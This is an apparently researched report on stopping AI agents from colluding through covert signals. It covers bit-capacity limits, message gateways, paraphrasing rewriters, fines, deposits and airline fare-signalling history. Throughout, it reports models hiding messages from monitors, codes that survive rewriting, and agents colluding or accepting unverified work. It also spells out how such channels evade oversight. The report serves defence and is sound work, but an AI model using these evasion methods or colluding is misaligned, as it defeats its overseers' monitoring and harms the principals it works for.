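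The content term stays above zero whenever agents can choose between plans, because a choice among M acceptable plans can carry up to log₂ M bits. This limit follows from the definition of mutual information: the information a chosen plan carries about a hidden fact equals the plan's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the fact is known. If colluders assign a different plan to each of M equally likely facts, the plan's entropy is log₂ M and the remaining entropy is zero, so the choice carries the full log₂ M bits. Selecting the plan by public draw removes these bits, as long as the agent did not write the list of plans.

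Tailor measured leakage by training a program, the decoder, to infer a hidden state from accepted messages. *Decoder advantage* is how much more often the decoder was right than a strategy of always guessing the most common state. In the strict tests, the decoder advantage was at most 0.0000, and the estimated mutual information was at most 0.0636 bits. The two figures are compatible because a message can make a state slightly less likely without changing the best guess. Utility, which combines task success with correct format and compliance, never fell below 0.886.

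Results were worse in tests with two small open models on a wider range of tasks. The highest decoder advantage was 0.02 for summarising and 0.35 for both negotiation and planning, where agents had many acceptable options. The log₂ M limit would predict this pattern. Utility fell as low as 0.43. In a separate test, a program searched for good signalling strategies. The decoder advantage stayed at or below 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits, as much as a choice among six options can carry. A low decoder advantage is therefore weak evidence that a channel is closed.

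Tailor also compared simpler safeguards.

| Safeguard | Utility | Decoder advantage | Tasks exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Audit after delivery | 0.705 | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Rule-based overseer | 0.806 | 0.000 | 68.8% |
| Fixed structure only | 0.900 | 0.000 | 83.3% |

Auditing after delivery changed nothing, since the other agents had already received the messages. A fixed structure alone brought the decoder advantage to zero and raised utility, perhaps because the models made fewer mistakes when they had to fill in set fields. The company can adopt a fixed structure with few resources, which is good news, but the comparison offers no evidence that the resource-intensive proofs add anything. Tailor argues that the proofs matter against stronger adversaries, which is plausible but would need a harder test. Tailor is the study's only author and designed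 the benchmark, so the figures are better evidence that the approach can work than of how well it would work elsewhere.

### Delay, lost expression and trust

With a proof for every message, Tailor's system took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. This delay would not matter for the order log, where entries already wait for a scheduled release, but it would add an hour and a half to a conversation of 200 turns. Tailor's faster version requires a proof only every sixth turn. The verifier still checks every message, and turns without a proof take about a third of a millisecond.

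Batching causes a longer delay. Under the rule that led to the 10:30 release, an entry appears between 15 and 30 minutes after its order arrives. This delay is harmless for routine parts but could be expensive for urgent ones. The company could let urgent orders skip the queue, but the agent could then choose among 15 possible minutes for each of those entries, which would restore 3.9 bits per entry. About one order a day is urgent, so the total would rise from 20 bits a day to about 24. This exception seems worth making, though the company should watch for agents that start marking more orders as urgent.

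Fixed forms also limit what honest agents can report. A form has no place for a problem its designer did not foresee, such as a supplier changing the material of a part. The company can add an "other" field, but this brings back free text, and the gateway then has to reject it, rewrite it or let it through despite the risk. Repairing a message instead of rejecting it involves a similar trade-off. If the gateway sorts an agent's tags without comment, work keeps moving, but the agent's strange ordering is hidden. The company can preserve that evidence by storing the originals for auditors, as it can with deleted comments.

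All of this requires the principal to trust the gateway. Reverse firewalls require very little trust, because they hold no secrets and the protocols they protect are already secure without them. A user can also place several in a row, from different suppliers, and is safe if any one of them works correctly. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) extends reverse firewalls to secure messaging. The company can chain its gateways in the same way, since sorting the tags twice gives the same result as sorting them once. If the first gateway erases a signal, a faulty second one cannot restore it.

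Gateways for agents usually have more power than this. Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker may fully control the agent, so they move passwords, keys and network connections to the gateway. The agent then has no credential it could use for another purpose, as OpenAI's agents did when they left notes in the package store. But whoever takes over the gateway gets everything it holds. The design also depends on sound hardware isolation, a core program small enough to verify, and managers who set the right permissions. For the same reason, a gateway that only sorts and schedules should be a simple program, not another language model, which would have free choices of its own.

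Outsiders can check part of the gateway's work by sampling the messages it accepts. If a share f of these messages breaks the rules and an auditor examines m at random, Tailor gives the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 60 samples, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation if one message in twenty breaks the rules, but only 45 per cent if one in a hundred does.

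The gateway also has to be the last program to handle a message and the only way into the log. Tailor treats any unchecked edit made after the verifier approves a message as a serious design fault, even a formatting change or one made by a human reviewer. If the purchasing agents can still write directly to the log, or to another file they both read, they can bypass the gateway's rules.

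## Rewriting free text before it is delivered

The "other" field in the order log has to hold prose, because agents use it to report problems the form has no place for. Prose has no single correct form that a gateway could impose, but the gateway can pass the text to a separate language model, the *rewriter*, which restates it in different words before the other agent sees it. Researchers call this *paraphrasing*. The rewriter rewords every message, much as the wartime censor changed "dead" to "deceased".

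### What a rewriter can remove

Suppose a supplier has switched a part from brass to steel. The purchasing agent knows four facts about the change: the new material, the extra weight, a two-day delay and an unchanged price. The field has room for two. The agent can choose any of 6 pairs, put either fact first, and phrase the result in, say, 1,000 natural ways, which makes 12,000 acceptable reports.

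| What the gateway does | Versions the other agent can tell apart | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the text as written | 12,000 | 13.55 |
| Redraws the wording | 12 | 3.58 |
| Also puts the facts in a set order | 6 | 2.58 |
| Also requires all four facts | 1 | 0 |

An ideal rewriter keeps only the meaning of the original and expresses it in new words. The agent's vocabulary, punctuation and layout do not affect the delivered text, so any signal in them is lost. But the rewriter must keep the facts because the principal wants them, so it also keeps the agent's choice of which facts to mention and stress. The receiver can learn at most the entropy of the meaning, which is 3.58 bits in this example.

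### Tests of rewriting

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early case for rewriting. They built programs that hid messages in a model's answers, had GPT-3.5 restate the answers, and estimated that a decoder could then almost always recover less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. If each of the company's 20 daily entries had a 200-character comment, the comments could carry about 12 bits a day at the rate per kilobyte, or as many as 40 if the limit is 2 bits per message regardless of length. Roger and Greenblatt left out hiding methods designed around the weaknesses of a particular rewriter, so their figure is weak evidence about senders that adapt.

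Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, studied senders that do learn, and asked whether training could produce hidden communication that nobody had intended. The incentive was a misspecified reward, one that fails to capture what the designer wants. The purchasing agents would have such a reward if the company scored them on keeping the gap between their prices small. The researchers trained agents either with reinforcement learning, which changed the models' parameters, or by having separate models study labelled examples and revise the agents' instructions, which left the parameters fixed.

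Both methods reliably produced models that hid information in ordinary-looking text, and the experiments showed that such collusion can arise from a badly chosen reward alone. Mathew and colleagues then tried a passive warden, which monitored the models' outputs, and an active one, which paraphrased their messages. Neither fully prevented the hidden communication. The experiments were designed to bring out the behaviour, so they show that it is possible, but not how often ordinary training would cause it.

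Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compared signals in layout, wording and meaning. They trained a model to plant a yes-or-no fact in summaries of loan applications and to read it back, using two signals of each type. They told a mild rewriter to keep every detail, and an aggressive one to disrupt any signal while preserving the content. The table shows how often the model still read the fact correctly after rewriting, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

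| Where the two signals were | No rewriting | Mild rewriter | Aggressive rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The mild rewriter fully removed only one of the six signals, although all were simple. The aggressive rewriter badly damaged the signals in layout and wording but barely affected those in meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found a similar pattern in models' written reasoning, where signals above the level of individual words survived a strong rewriter better than keywords did. A rewriter given the strategy could close much of the channel.

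### Breaking a code and preventing one

In *Despite Instructions*, pairs of models came to share private meaning in monitored messages. A rewriter changed three pairs' messages from the first exchange onward, and all three pairs still learned to communicate.

Rewriting does more damage to an existing code than to one developed with the rewriter in place, because an existing code is only one way of using the channel. If that code depends on wording, rewording the messages destroys it at once, even when agents could still signal through their choice of facts. Agents that start out with the rewriter can look for a code that survives rewriting.

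Suppose the purchasing agents have learned to pass one bit through the phrasing of their reports. Once the gateway starts to redraw the phrasing, the receiver is right only half the time. Suppose two new agents then start with the rewriter already in place and repeat whatever has worked, as players in a signalling game do. Repeating a phrase that preceded a success doesn't help them, because the receiver never sees it. The choice of facts does reach the receiver, so repeating a pair of facts that worked makes another success more likely. The agents can therefore drift towards using the 3.58 bits that survive rewriting without working out what the rewriter does.

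The loan experiment may show the same effect. For one of the wording signals, the reader was right only 38 per cent of the time after aggressive rewriting, which is worse than chance. It had learned the code from unaltered summaries and was still applying it. A reader that received feedback on the rewritten text could reverse its answers and be right 62 per cent of the time. That is only about 0.04 bits per summary, but it shows how a test with a fixed reader can understate the information that survives rewriting.

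To find out whether its rewriter works, a company should therefore let test agents practise under it with the same feedback they would get on the job. The company can also slow the purchasing agents' learning by withholding its price check results, though they may infer some of these from what the company does next. Switching between rewriters would disturb a code that relies on one rewriter's habits, but not a code based on which facts the agents include.

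### Lost precision

Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare the loan summaries with their rewritten versions. It rated the content as damaged in 3 per cent of the mild rewriter's versions and 16 per cent of the aggressive rewriter's. Exact figures became vague or disappeared. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, and in another, twelve years became "a decade and a half". At this rate, the aggressive rewriter would damage about three comments a day if all 20 daily entries had them.

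Aggressive rewriting also made a model more likely to accept applications, because vague language hid some of the bad news. In a test on 2,000 summaries with no planted signal, the model's accuracy fell from 67 to 59 per cent on applications it should reject and rose from 71 to 74 per cent on those it should accept. The company could have the same problem if a rewriter softened an agent's warning about a supplier.

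The loss can be much larger for agents that depend on each other's details. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a team of agents wrote software together, attempting five small games ten times each. Without rewriting, 15 of the 50 attempts fully passed. Only 4 passed with a rewriter that ignored the context of each message, and 3 with one that took it into account. Some covert capacity still remained. The test is a poor guide to what current models can do, since the team passed only 30 per cent of its attempts even without rewriting, but the difficulty is general because programmers need exact names and numbers.

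Errors accumulate when a text is rewritten many times. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. It answered about 96 per cent of factual questions about the articles correctly at first, but fewer than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that three leading models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.4 per cent per round, but the errors were sparse and severe.

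Rewriting harms some uses of a text more than others. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times in succession. The notes remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became steadily worse for assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on fine detail. A gateway should therefore rewrite each message only once, from the original. Shared memory needs particular care because one agent's note may quote another's, and the quoted text would then be rewritten again.

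The company can avoid much of the damage by rewriting only the copy that the other purchasing agent reads. The warehouse would see the original, with its figures intact.

### The price of a second model

Rewriting requires a second model to process every message. In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt calculated that having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's output would add only 5 per cent to the price but 50 per cent to the time, because GPT-3.5 was much cheaper than GPT-4 but only twice as fast.

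A rewriter that takes little compute also suits Roger and Greenblatt's security argument. They wanted a model too weak to read a hidden message, since a model that can read it might preserve it. But a weak model is also limited in what it can safely change. For example, it may notice that two steps in a computer program might be interchangeable without knowing whether swapping them would break something. It may also recognise that an agent's choice of example could be a signal, but be unable to find another example that works as well.

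On maths questions, GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers after GPT-3.5 rewrote them, but on a broader set of instructions, rewriting lowered measured performance by 8 per cent. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to rewrite, such as an unusual example where a standard one would do. They also warn that rewriting may reduce quality too much if the best models become far more capable than the best model that a principal can trust as a rewriter.

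### Rewriters that share the agents' associations

A rewriter closely related to the agents may understand their code and treat it as part of the content. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in a cipher. Other models based on GPT-4.1 seemed to recover more of the hidden content than models based on GPT-5 did. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models may share tendencies that help them read the cipher, though stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference.

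A rewriter can also add traces of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal, then trained another copy of the model on the rest. When the animal was a dolphin, the copy chose dolphins as its favourite 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was still 18 points when the original sentences were hostile to dolphins.

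Only two of the five animals produced a strong effect, and the copy had to train on 10,000 examples. The result is therefore not evidence that a purchasing agent would pick up a preference by reading the log, but it would matter if the company later used the rewritten log to train new agents.

One precaution is to use a rewriter from a different model family than the agents. This is sensible but not well tested, since Gisler and colleagues tested only copies of one model and describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. A related model may be the better auditor because it is more likely to notice the agents' code. The company could have a related model inspect the stored originals and an unrelated one rewrite what the agents see. Neither choice of model would remove a signal that an agent sends through which facts it includes.

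### Giving the rewriter a narrower task

Anwar and colleagues also trained a small model to restate coded reasoning so that a reader without the code could use it as well as a reader who had it. On a simple task of tracking coin flips, this nearly eliminated the steganographic gap, the advantage a reader gains from knowing the code. Such a rewriter makes the signal legible instead of destroying it, so an overseer can act on it. However, the training relied on examples of the code and on a reader who knew it, just as the more successful rewriter in Zhou and May's study had to know the strategy. The approach therefore helps most against codes the principal has already found.

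When nobody knows the code, the company can have the rewriter limit every report to answers to set questions, such as what has changed, whether the part still fits and when it will arrive. An agent that has to answer all of them can no longer signal by choosing which facts to mention. It could still signal by giving false answers, but the company can check those against the supplier's own notice. Once the questions are this specific, typed fields do the same job without the rewriter's expense or mistakes.

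Free text is then needed only for problems that no question anticipates, and a person is often the best reader for those. The agent can send its full report to the warehouse staff, while the other purchasing agent sees only a flag marking a problem with the part. The flag can still carry one covert bit, because the agent decides when to raise it.

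## Making signals costly

The gateway leaves agents one free choice in each order log entry, the priority code, and its single bit is enough for the scheme with the first quotes. The company needs the code, so it may have to leave the choice open and make misuse expensive. It could charge for codes, ration them, fine agents caught misusing them in an audit, or change what the agents earn by working together.

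An AI agent owns no money, so a cost has to reduce something the agent pursues, such as its task budget, its score or its reward in training. Requiring extra effort may not be enough to deter signaling. OpenAI's agents kept sharing files through the package store even after doing so became laborious.

### Pricing the last bit

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pair gets $10 from an order if the second agent makes the same choice as the first, either doing a full search or taking the first quote. If their choices differ, the company investigates and the pair gets nothing. Without a signal, the second agent guesses right half the time, so the pair averages $5 an order. A reliable signal raises this to $10, so the bit is worth $5 an order.

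A flat fee on every priority code would have to exceed $5 to end the signalling. But the codes save the company only 40 cents an order, so an honest agent that weighs the fee against this saving will stop using them once the fee passes 40 cents. Between 40 cents and $5, only colluders would keep paying. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds a related effect, that parties who pay to report facts to a decision-maker typically never reveal all they know.

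The company would do better to make the ordinary code free and charge only for the urgent one. Five orders in 100 are urgent, and the urgent code saves $8 on each, so honest agents will use it as long as the charge is below $8. Colluders can use the free code to report a full search and pay for the urgent code only to report a first quote. If they didn't pay, the second agent would search and the two would not match, so they would pay up to $10. No charge can be both high enough to stop the signal and low enough to preserve honest use, but the two limits are now only $2 apart. If a match were worth only $6 to the pair, a charge of $7 would do both.

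A budget caps how often an agent can use the urgent code instead of charging for each use. In 100 orders, an honest agent needs the code five times on average, and more than eight times in about 6 per cent of cases if urgent orders arrive independently. With a budget of eight, an agent can send about 203 billion different sequences of codes, so it can convey at most about 38 bits per 100 orders, compared with 100 bits without a budget. After covering its real urgent orders, it would usually have about three urgent codes left for signals. The budget therefore limits the scheme but doesn't end it, and it occasionally delays a part that a plant needs.

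An audit that makes no mistakes costs honest agents nothing. Suppose the company checks one entry in ten. If the auditor can always tell when an agent chose a code as a signal, a fine above $50 is enough, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 cancels the $5 the bit is worth. More realistically, the auditor can check only whether an order was urgent. An agent that signals with the ordinary code is then never caught, so the fine for a false urgent code has to exceed $100.

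| Measure | Honest use stops above | Signalling stops above |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on every code | $0.40 | $5 |
| Charge for the urgent code only | $8 | $10 |
| Fine for any code used as a signal, 10% audited | No limit | $50 |
| Fine for a false urgent code, 10% audited | No limit | $100 |

### What the auditor has to know

Real auditors make mistakes. Let *d* be the share of false urgent codes that the auditor recognises, and *e* the share of honest ones that it condemns by mistake. With a fine of F dollars, a colluder expects to lose 0.1*d*F each time it uses the code, and an honest agent 0.1*e*F. The fine has to make the colluder's loss larger than $10 and keep the honest agent's below $8. Some fine can do both only if

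*e*/*d* < 0.8.

The audit rate doesn't affect whether a fine can work, because the company can make up for rare audits with larger fines. If the auditor recognises half of the false codes and wrongly condemns one honest code in ten, any fine above $200 deters the colluders, and at $200 an honest agent expects to lose only $2 per urgent order. If the auditor instead wrongly condemns 45 per cent of honest codes, no fine works. A charge on the urgent code fails here because, like an auditor that condemns every code, it penalises honest and false codes alike.

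Large fines have a limited deterrent effect because an agent cannot lose more than its whole score or budget, and an agent that expects the company to replace it soon may not care about losing either.

The fine should also grow with the offence. If an agent pays the same amount however many false codes the audit finds, it has no reason to stop after the first. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the economist Joseph Harrington's cartel model, in which fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

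Garra tested a penalty of this kind on two language-model agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent's penalty depended on how far prices were above the competitive level and for how long. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. The table gives results under instructions that had led to high prices, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

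| Measure | Average price on this scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty that grows with the overcharge | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked better than the warning, though the evidence is weak, with only seven runs per condition on a single model. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also added ordinary competition, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from disrupting coordination. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly because the market was a simulation. The company with the purchasing agents does not know what price a full search would have found, and would have little reason to worry about the code if it did.

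### When a cost makes a signal believable

Economists have studied costly signals mostly as a way to be believed. In 1973 Michael Spence showed how able job applicants could prove their ability by getting an education, even a useless one, if it was too costly for less able applicants to get. A fee on a covert signal can make it more believable in the same way.

Purchasing agents that the company ranks against each other have a reason to falsely claim that they took the first quote. Suppose this lie is worth $3 to an agent that has searched fully, while an agent that really took the first quote gains $10 if the other does the same. If the code is free, both agents send it and the receiver learns nothing. If sending it costs $4, only the truthful agent pays, so the receiver can believe the code. Any charge between $3 and $10 would have the same effect, including the $7 that would have spared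 urgent orders. Ranking the agents and charging for the code may therefore help them collude when the company does both, even if each measure makes sense alone.

*Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds costly messages to Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender publicly destroy some of its own money. In the standard version, a sender with bias *b* can reveal the state θ exactly by burning 2*b*θ. Slightly overstating θ gains the sender about 2*b* per unit of overstatement, but it must also burn 2*b* more per unit, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

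This precision can cost more than it is worth. With *b* = 0.05, the sender burns 0.05 on average. The best free messages leave each agent with an error of about 0.016, so removing that error saves the two agents 0.032 together. A pair that shared its gains would therefore prefer the vaguer free messages. Agents with conflicting interests might still burn money, because a receiver that has come to expect it may distrust a sender that doesn't.

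Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, corrected part of Austen-Smith and Banks's analysis and confirmed that burning money can reveal all of a sender's information. He also proved that as the amount a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk. Setting a low cap on how much agents can burn therefore limits how much credibility they can gain this way.

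Penalties for false statements have a similar side effect. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models a sender whose penalty grows with the size of its lie. The sender still exaggerates, but by a limited amount, and a receiver who knows this can correct for it. If the company adds a field for the number of quotes an agent obtained and fines false answers, it gets a more reliable record of each search. The other purchasing agent would get the same record, so the company should hide that field from it.

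In *Money talks?*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested how people combine words and money. Their 220 participants played as senders and receivers over 45 rounds. Each sender saw a number from 0 to 10, then sent a free message and could also burn points. The senders' bias was 1, 2 or 4, equivalent to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 on Crawford and Sobel's scale.

Senders relied mainly on free messages. They began to burn points when the number was high and the bias large, but far fewer than full revelation would require. Senders who burned points exaggerated less, and receivers trusted them more. In the last 20 rounds, the correlation between messages and receivers' actions was 0.94 at the smallest bias and 0.45 at the largest, where free messages should in theory convey nothing. A model with lying costs and no burned money fitted the results best.

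This matters only when sender and receiver want different things. If they want the same thing, *b* is zero, and so is the amount the sender needs to burn, 2*b*θ. The receiver already believes the free message, so a charge can only make signalling less attractive. The company therefore needs some idea of how far its agents' interests differ before it sets a charge. For agents like those in the OpenAI incident, the difference is probably small.

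### Paying agents to report each other

An agent that takes part in a covert scheme knows the code, which an auditor may never work out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose paying agents to reveal what they know. Every agent puts down a deposit when it joins the system. If an agent reports a collusive group of *n* members, the manager checks whether the others go on to behave as the report predicts. If they do, the reporter receives the deposits of the other *n* − 1 members. The reporter must also put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false.

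The second deposit discourages invented reports only if the manager rarely accepts them. With deposits of equal size, a false report is profitable whenever the manager's chance of accepting it is above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of agents in the alleged group, including the reporter. This threshold is one half for an accusation against one partner and one fifth for an alleged group of five, so the company should demand better evidence for larger conspiracies.

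Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents that competed for tasks worth 100 points each. With no deposit, the models always colluded. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 points, but DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 2,000. At the most random setting, collusion fell to near zero in all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 points.

Both the reward for reporting and the threat of losing the deposit mattered. Without the reward, GPT-5.4's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53 to 67 per cent. DeepSeek's rate fell at first as the deposit grew, but rebounded to 53 per cent at 4,000. Anonymity also reduced collusion. When Liu and colleagues removed it, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63 to 85 per cent.

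These rates support the idea that models respond to such incentives, at least when they are shown the rules. The simulation is weaker evidence that the system recovers by itself, because the runs where task completion returned to normal included one agent that reported the others. The new method also gets a perfect score on every benchmark in the comparison with rival defences, but those scores rest largely on the argument that collusion never starts.

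For the purchasing agents, the reward has to outweigh everything a reporter gives up. A reliable bit is worth $5 an order, or $500 over the next 100 orders. If the agents share this equally, each expects $250, so a smaller reward would not tempt either of them. Besides a confession, the company would get the code, which it could check against old entries, give to an auditor, and use to improve the rewriter.

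Colluders can respond by demanding deposits of their own, which a member loses if it reports the others. Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to defeat this, since the group cannot punish a member it cannot identify. That protection is weak when only two agents collude, because a purchasing agent that did not report the scheme can easily guess who did. The company could leave some doubt by also running random audits.

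The company also benefits when colluders keep secrets from each other. In the late 1990s the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort analysed collusion as a side contract between people who hide information from each other. Such a contract can fail even when all of them would gain from it. Suppose the first purchasing agent gains $10 if the second stops searching, and can repay it with favours. Stopping costs the second agent either $2 or $8, with equal probability, and only that agent knows which. If the first agent offers favours worth $8, the second always accepts and the first keeps $2. If it offers $2, the second accepts half the time and the first keeps $8 when it does, an average of $4. The first agent therefore offers $2, and half the deals fail.

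The agents cannot resolve their uncertainty about each other's costs by talking, because an agent whose cost is $2 has a strong incentive to claim it is $8. The company can preserve this uncertainty by hiding each agent's instructions, rewards and results from the other. This will work less well if both agents are copies of one model doing the same job, because each can estimate the other's costs from its own.

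### Agents that ignore the price

Fines and rewards work only if agents change their behaviour in response. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this on pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the full log of how it was done. But the logs ran to thousands of characters and each message could hold only 200, so agents had to reject all work to follow the rules. Agents earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of the work, which was usually good. They gradually began to accept work they had not verified, and Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents in a pair did so.

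Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs at the point where this had happened twice, then resumed each history with one change. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
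| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty alone had no significant effect, and the message naming the violation had a clear effect in only one model. However, the penalty gave the agents only a weak incentive to comply. If the partner's work is good nine times in ten, accepting it earns 9 points on average without the penalty and −1 with it, while rejecting it earns 1. Rejecting was therefore better by only two points, and the agents had only four rounds to adjust, while Garra's agents had 300 periods. The results after the reward stopped are harder to attribute to a weak penalty, because the agents then had nothing to gain by breaking the rule.

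Replacing only one agent was not enough either. While the reward was still in place, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced member returned to collusion within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for entirely new pairs. A company that rewards one purchasing agent for reporting the other should therefore reset both.

Making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable remedy that left memory intact. Once complete logs fitted through the channel, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty. The narrow channel had helped cause the collusion, because the agents could not get the evidence they needed through it to do their job properly. A principal that strips or rations messages should check that its agents can still follow every other rule.

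Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same game to train agents not to collude. They first showed why it is risky to penalise only the harm that collusion causes. Suppose training gives an agent one point for a correct verdict, takes one away for a wrong verdict, and adds a penalty λ if the agent accepts bad work. If the partner's work is good with probability *p*, accepting it unread still pays unless

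λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.87, the rate in their tests, the penalty has to exceed about 11. At 0.99 it has to exceed 196, because a more capable partner gives the agent fewer chances to be caught.

Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for basing their verdicts on evidence. An agent lost a point whenever it accepted work without the complete log, even if the work was good. It gained a point for a correct verdict based on the log, and got no points for rejecting work when the log was missing. Training only on verdicts made the agents worse at their own tasks, so the researchers rewarded those too. After 192 training games, they tested the model, Qwen3.6-27B, on ten new sequences of tasks.

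| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent completes its own task correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Agent accepts when the log has arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The agents kept their memories and were still told that their rejections had been wrong. The effect also held with a reworded rule and different message limits. But all the tests used the same game, and the training depended on a simple program that could check whether the log had arrived, while no such program can detect whether a priority code has a second meaning.

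But software can count quotes, so the company could use the method to train its agents to require other quotes on record before accepting a price. It may not need to train both agents. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the untrained agent accepted unverified work about as often as before, but both agents accepted it in only 8.5 per cent of rounds.

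## What happened when markets removed signalling fields

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from short experiments with students or language models, but in the 1990s US regulators twice removed signalling details from channels that competing firms used in real markets. The Justice Department restricted what airlines could put in a shared fare database, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted how telecoms firms could write their bids in radio spectrum auctions. Neither regulator could close the channel, because travel agents needed the fares and the auctioneer needed the bids.

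### Negotiating through airline fares

US airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which they jointly owned. ATP passed the fares on to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. An airline could attach up to two footnotes to each fare, each with a code such as "A" or "32". A footnote could contain a *first ticket date*, when the fare was supposed to go on sale, or a *last ticket date*, when it was supposed to end. Neither date was binding, so an airline could announce a higher fare for next month without losing any sales, a kind of message game theorists call cheap talk.

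The government sued ATP and eight airlines in December 1992. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) sets out the alleged scheme and the final settlement. One airline would file a higher fare with a future first ticket date. Its rivals could agree by filing the same fare and date, or counter by filing different ones. Airlines that needed more time postponed the date. An airline could put the same footnote code on fares for several routes to show that it wanted rivals to treat them as a package.

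In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but its fares had a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discounts back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

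The government identified more than fifty such agreements. An economist working for the government studied 29 of the 400 markets affected by one agreement and estimated that travellers there had overpaid by at least $11 million. According to Deseret News, the government estimated the increase in fares across all markets at up to half a billion dollars between 1988 and 1992. No court tested these figures because the airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing.

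### What the settlement removed

The government argued that travellers gained little from the ticket dates. The dates were wrong 54 per cent of the time. In 28 per cent of cases, a fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13 per cent the airline withdrew it early. Travel agents could not see the footnote codes. The government's reasoning is close to weighing a field's value against the bits it can carry, although the government did not count bits.

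One traveller objected that advance notice of lower fares had helped him save money. The Department of Justice replied that airlines could still publish different fares for different travel dates, as long as customers could buy them immediately. It also explained that regulators had once required airlines to file fare changes in advance for review. Airlines had kept announcing changes in advance after regulators no longer needed the notice, and a field in an agents' log can easily outlast its purpose in the same way.

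The settlement restricted several details at once.

| Detail | Restriction | What airlines could still do |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | Banned | Sell tickets now for later travel |
| Last ticket date | Banned, with exceptions | Use one for an advertised promotion or to match a rival's sale |
| Footnote code | No codes for empty footnotes, and no two codes for identical ones | Use one code for each footnote with real content |
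| Tag that groups fares for processing | Hidden from other airlines | Use it with ATP |
| Fare code | Limited to fare class and terms of sale or travel | Describe the ticket |

The rule on duplicate footnote codes is an example of a fixed form. The settlement also barred ATP from showing airlines a fare change before the change reached the reservation systems, so the airlines could no longer negotiate in private.

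A further clause banned any other information about planned fares. The government's examples included detailed press releases and arbitrary travel dates used to link fares on different routes. A court can apply such a clause by asking what a message was for, which a gateway that checks only the form of a message cannot do.

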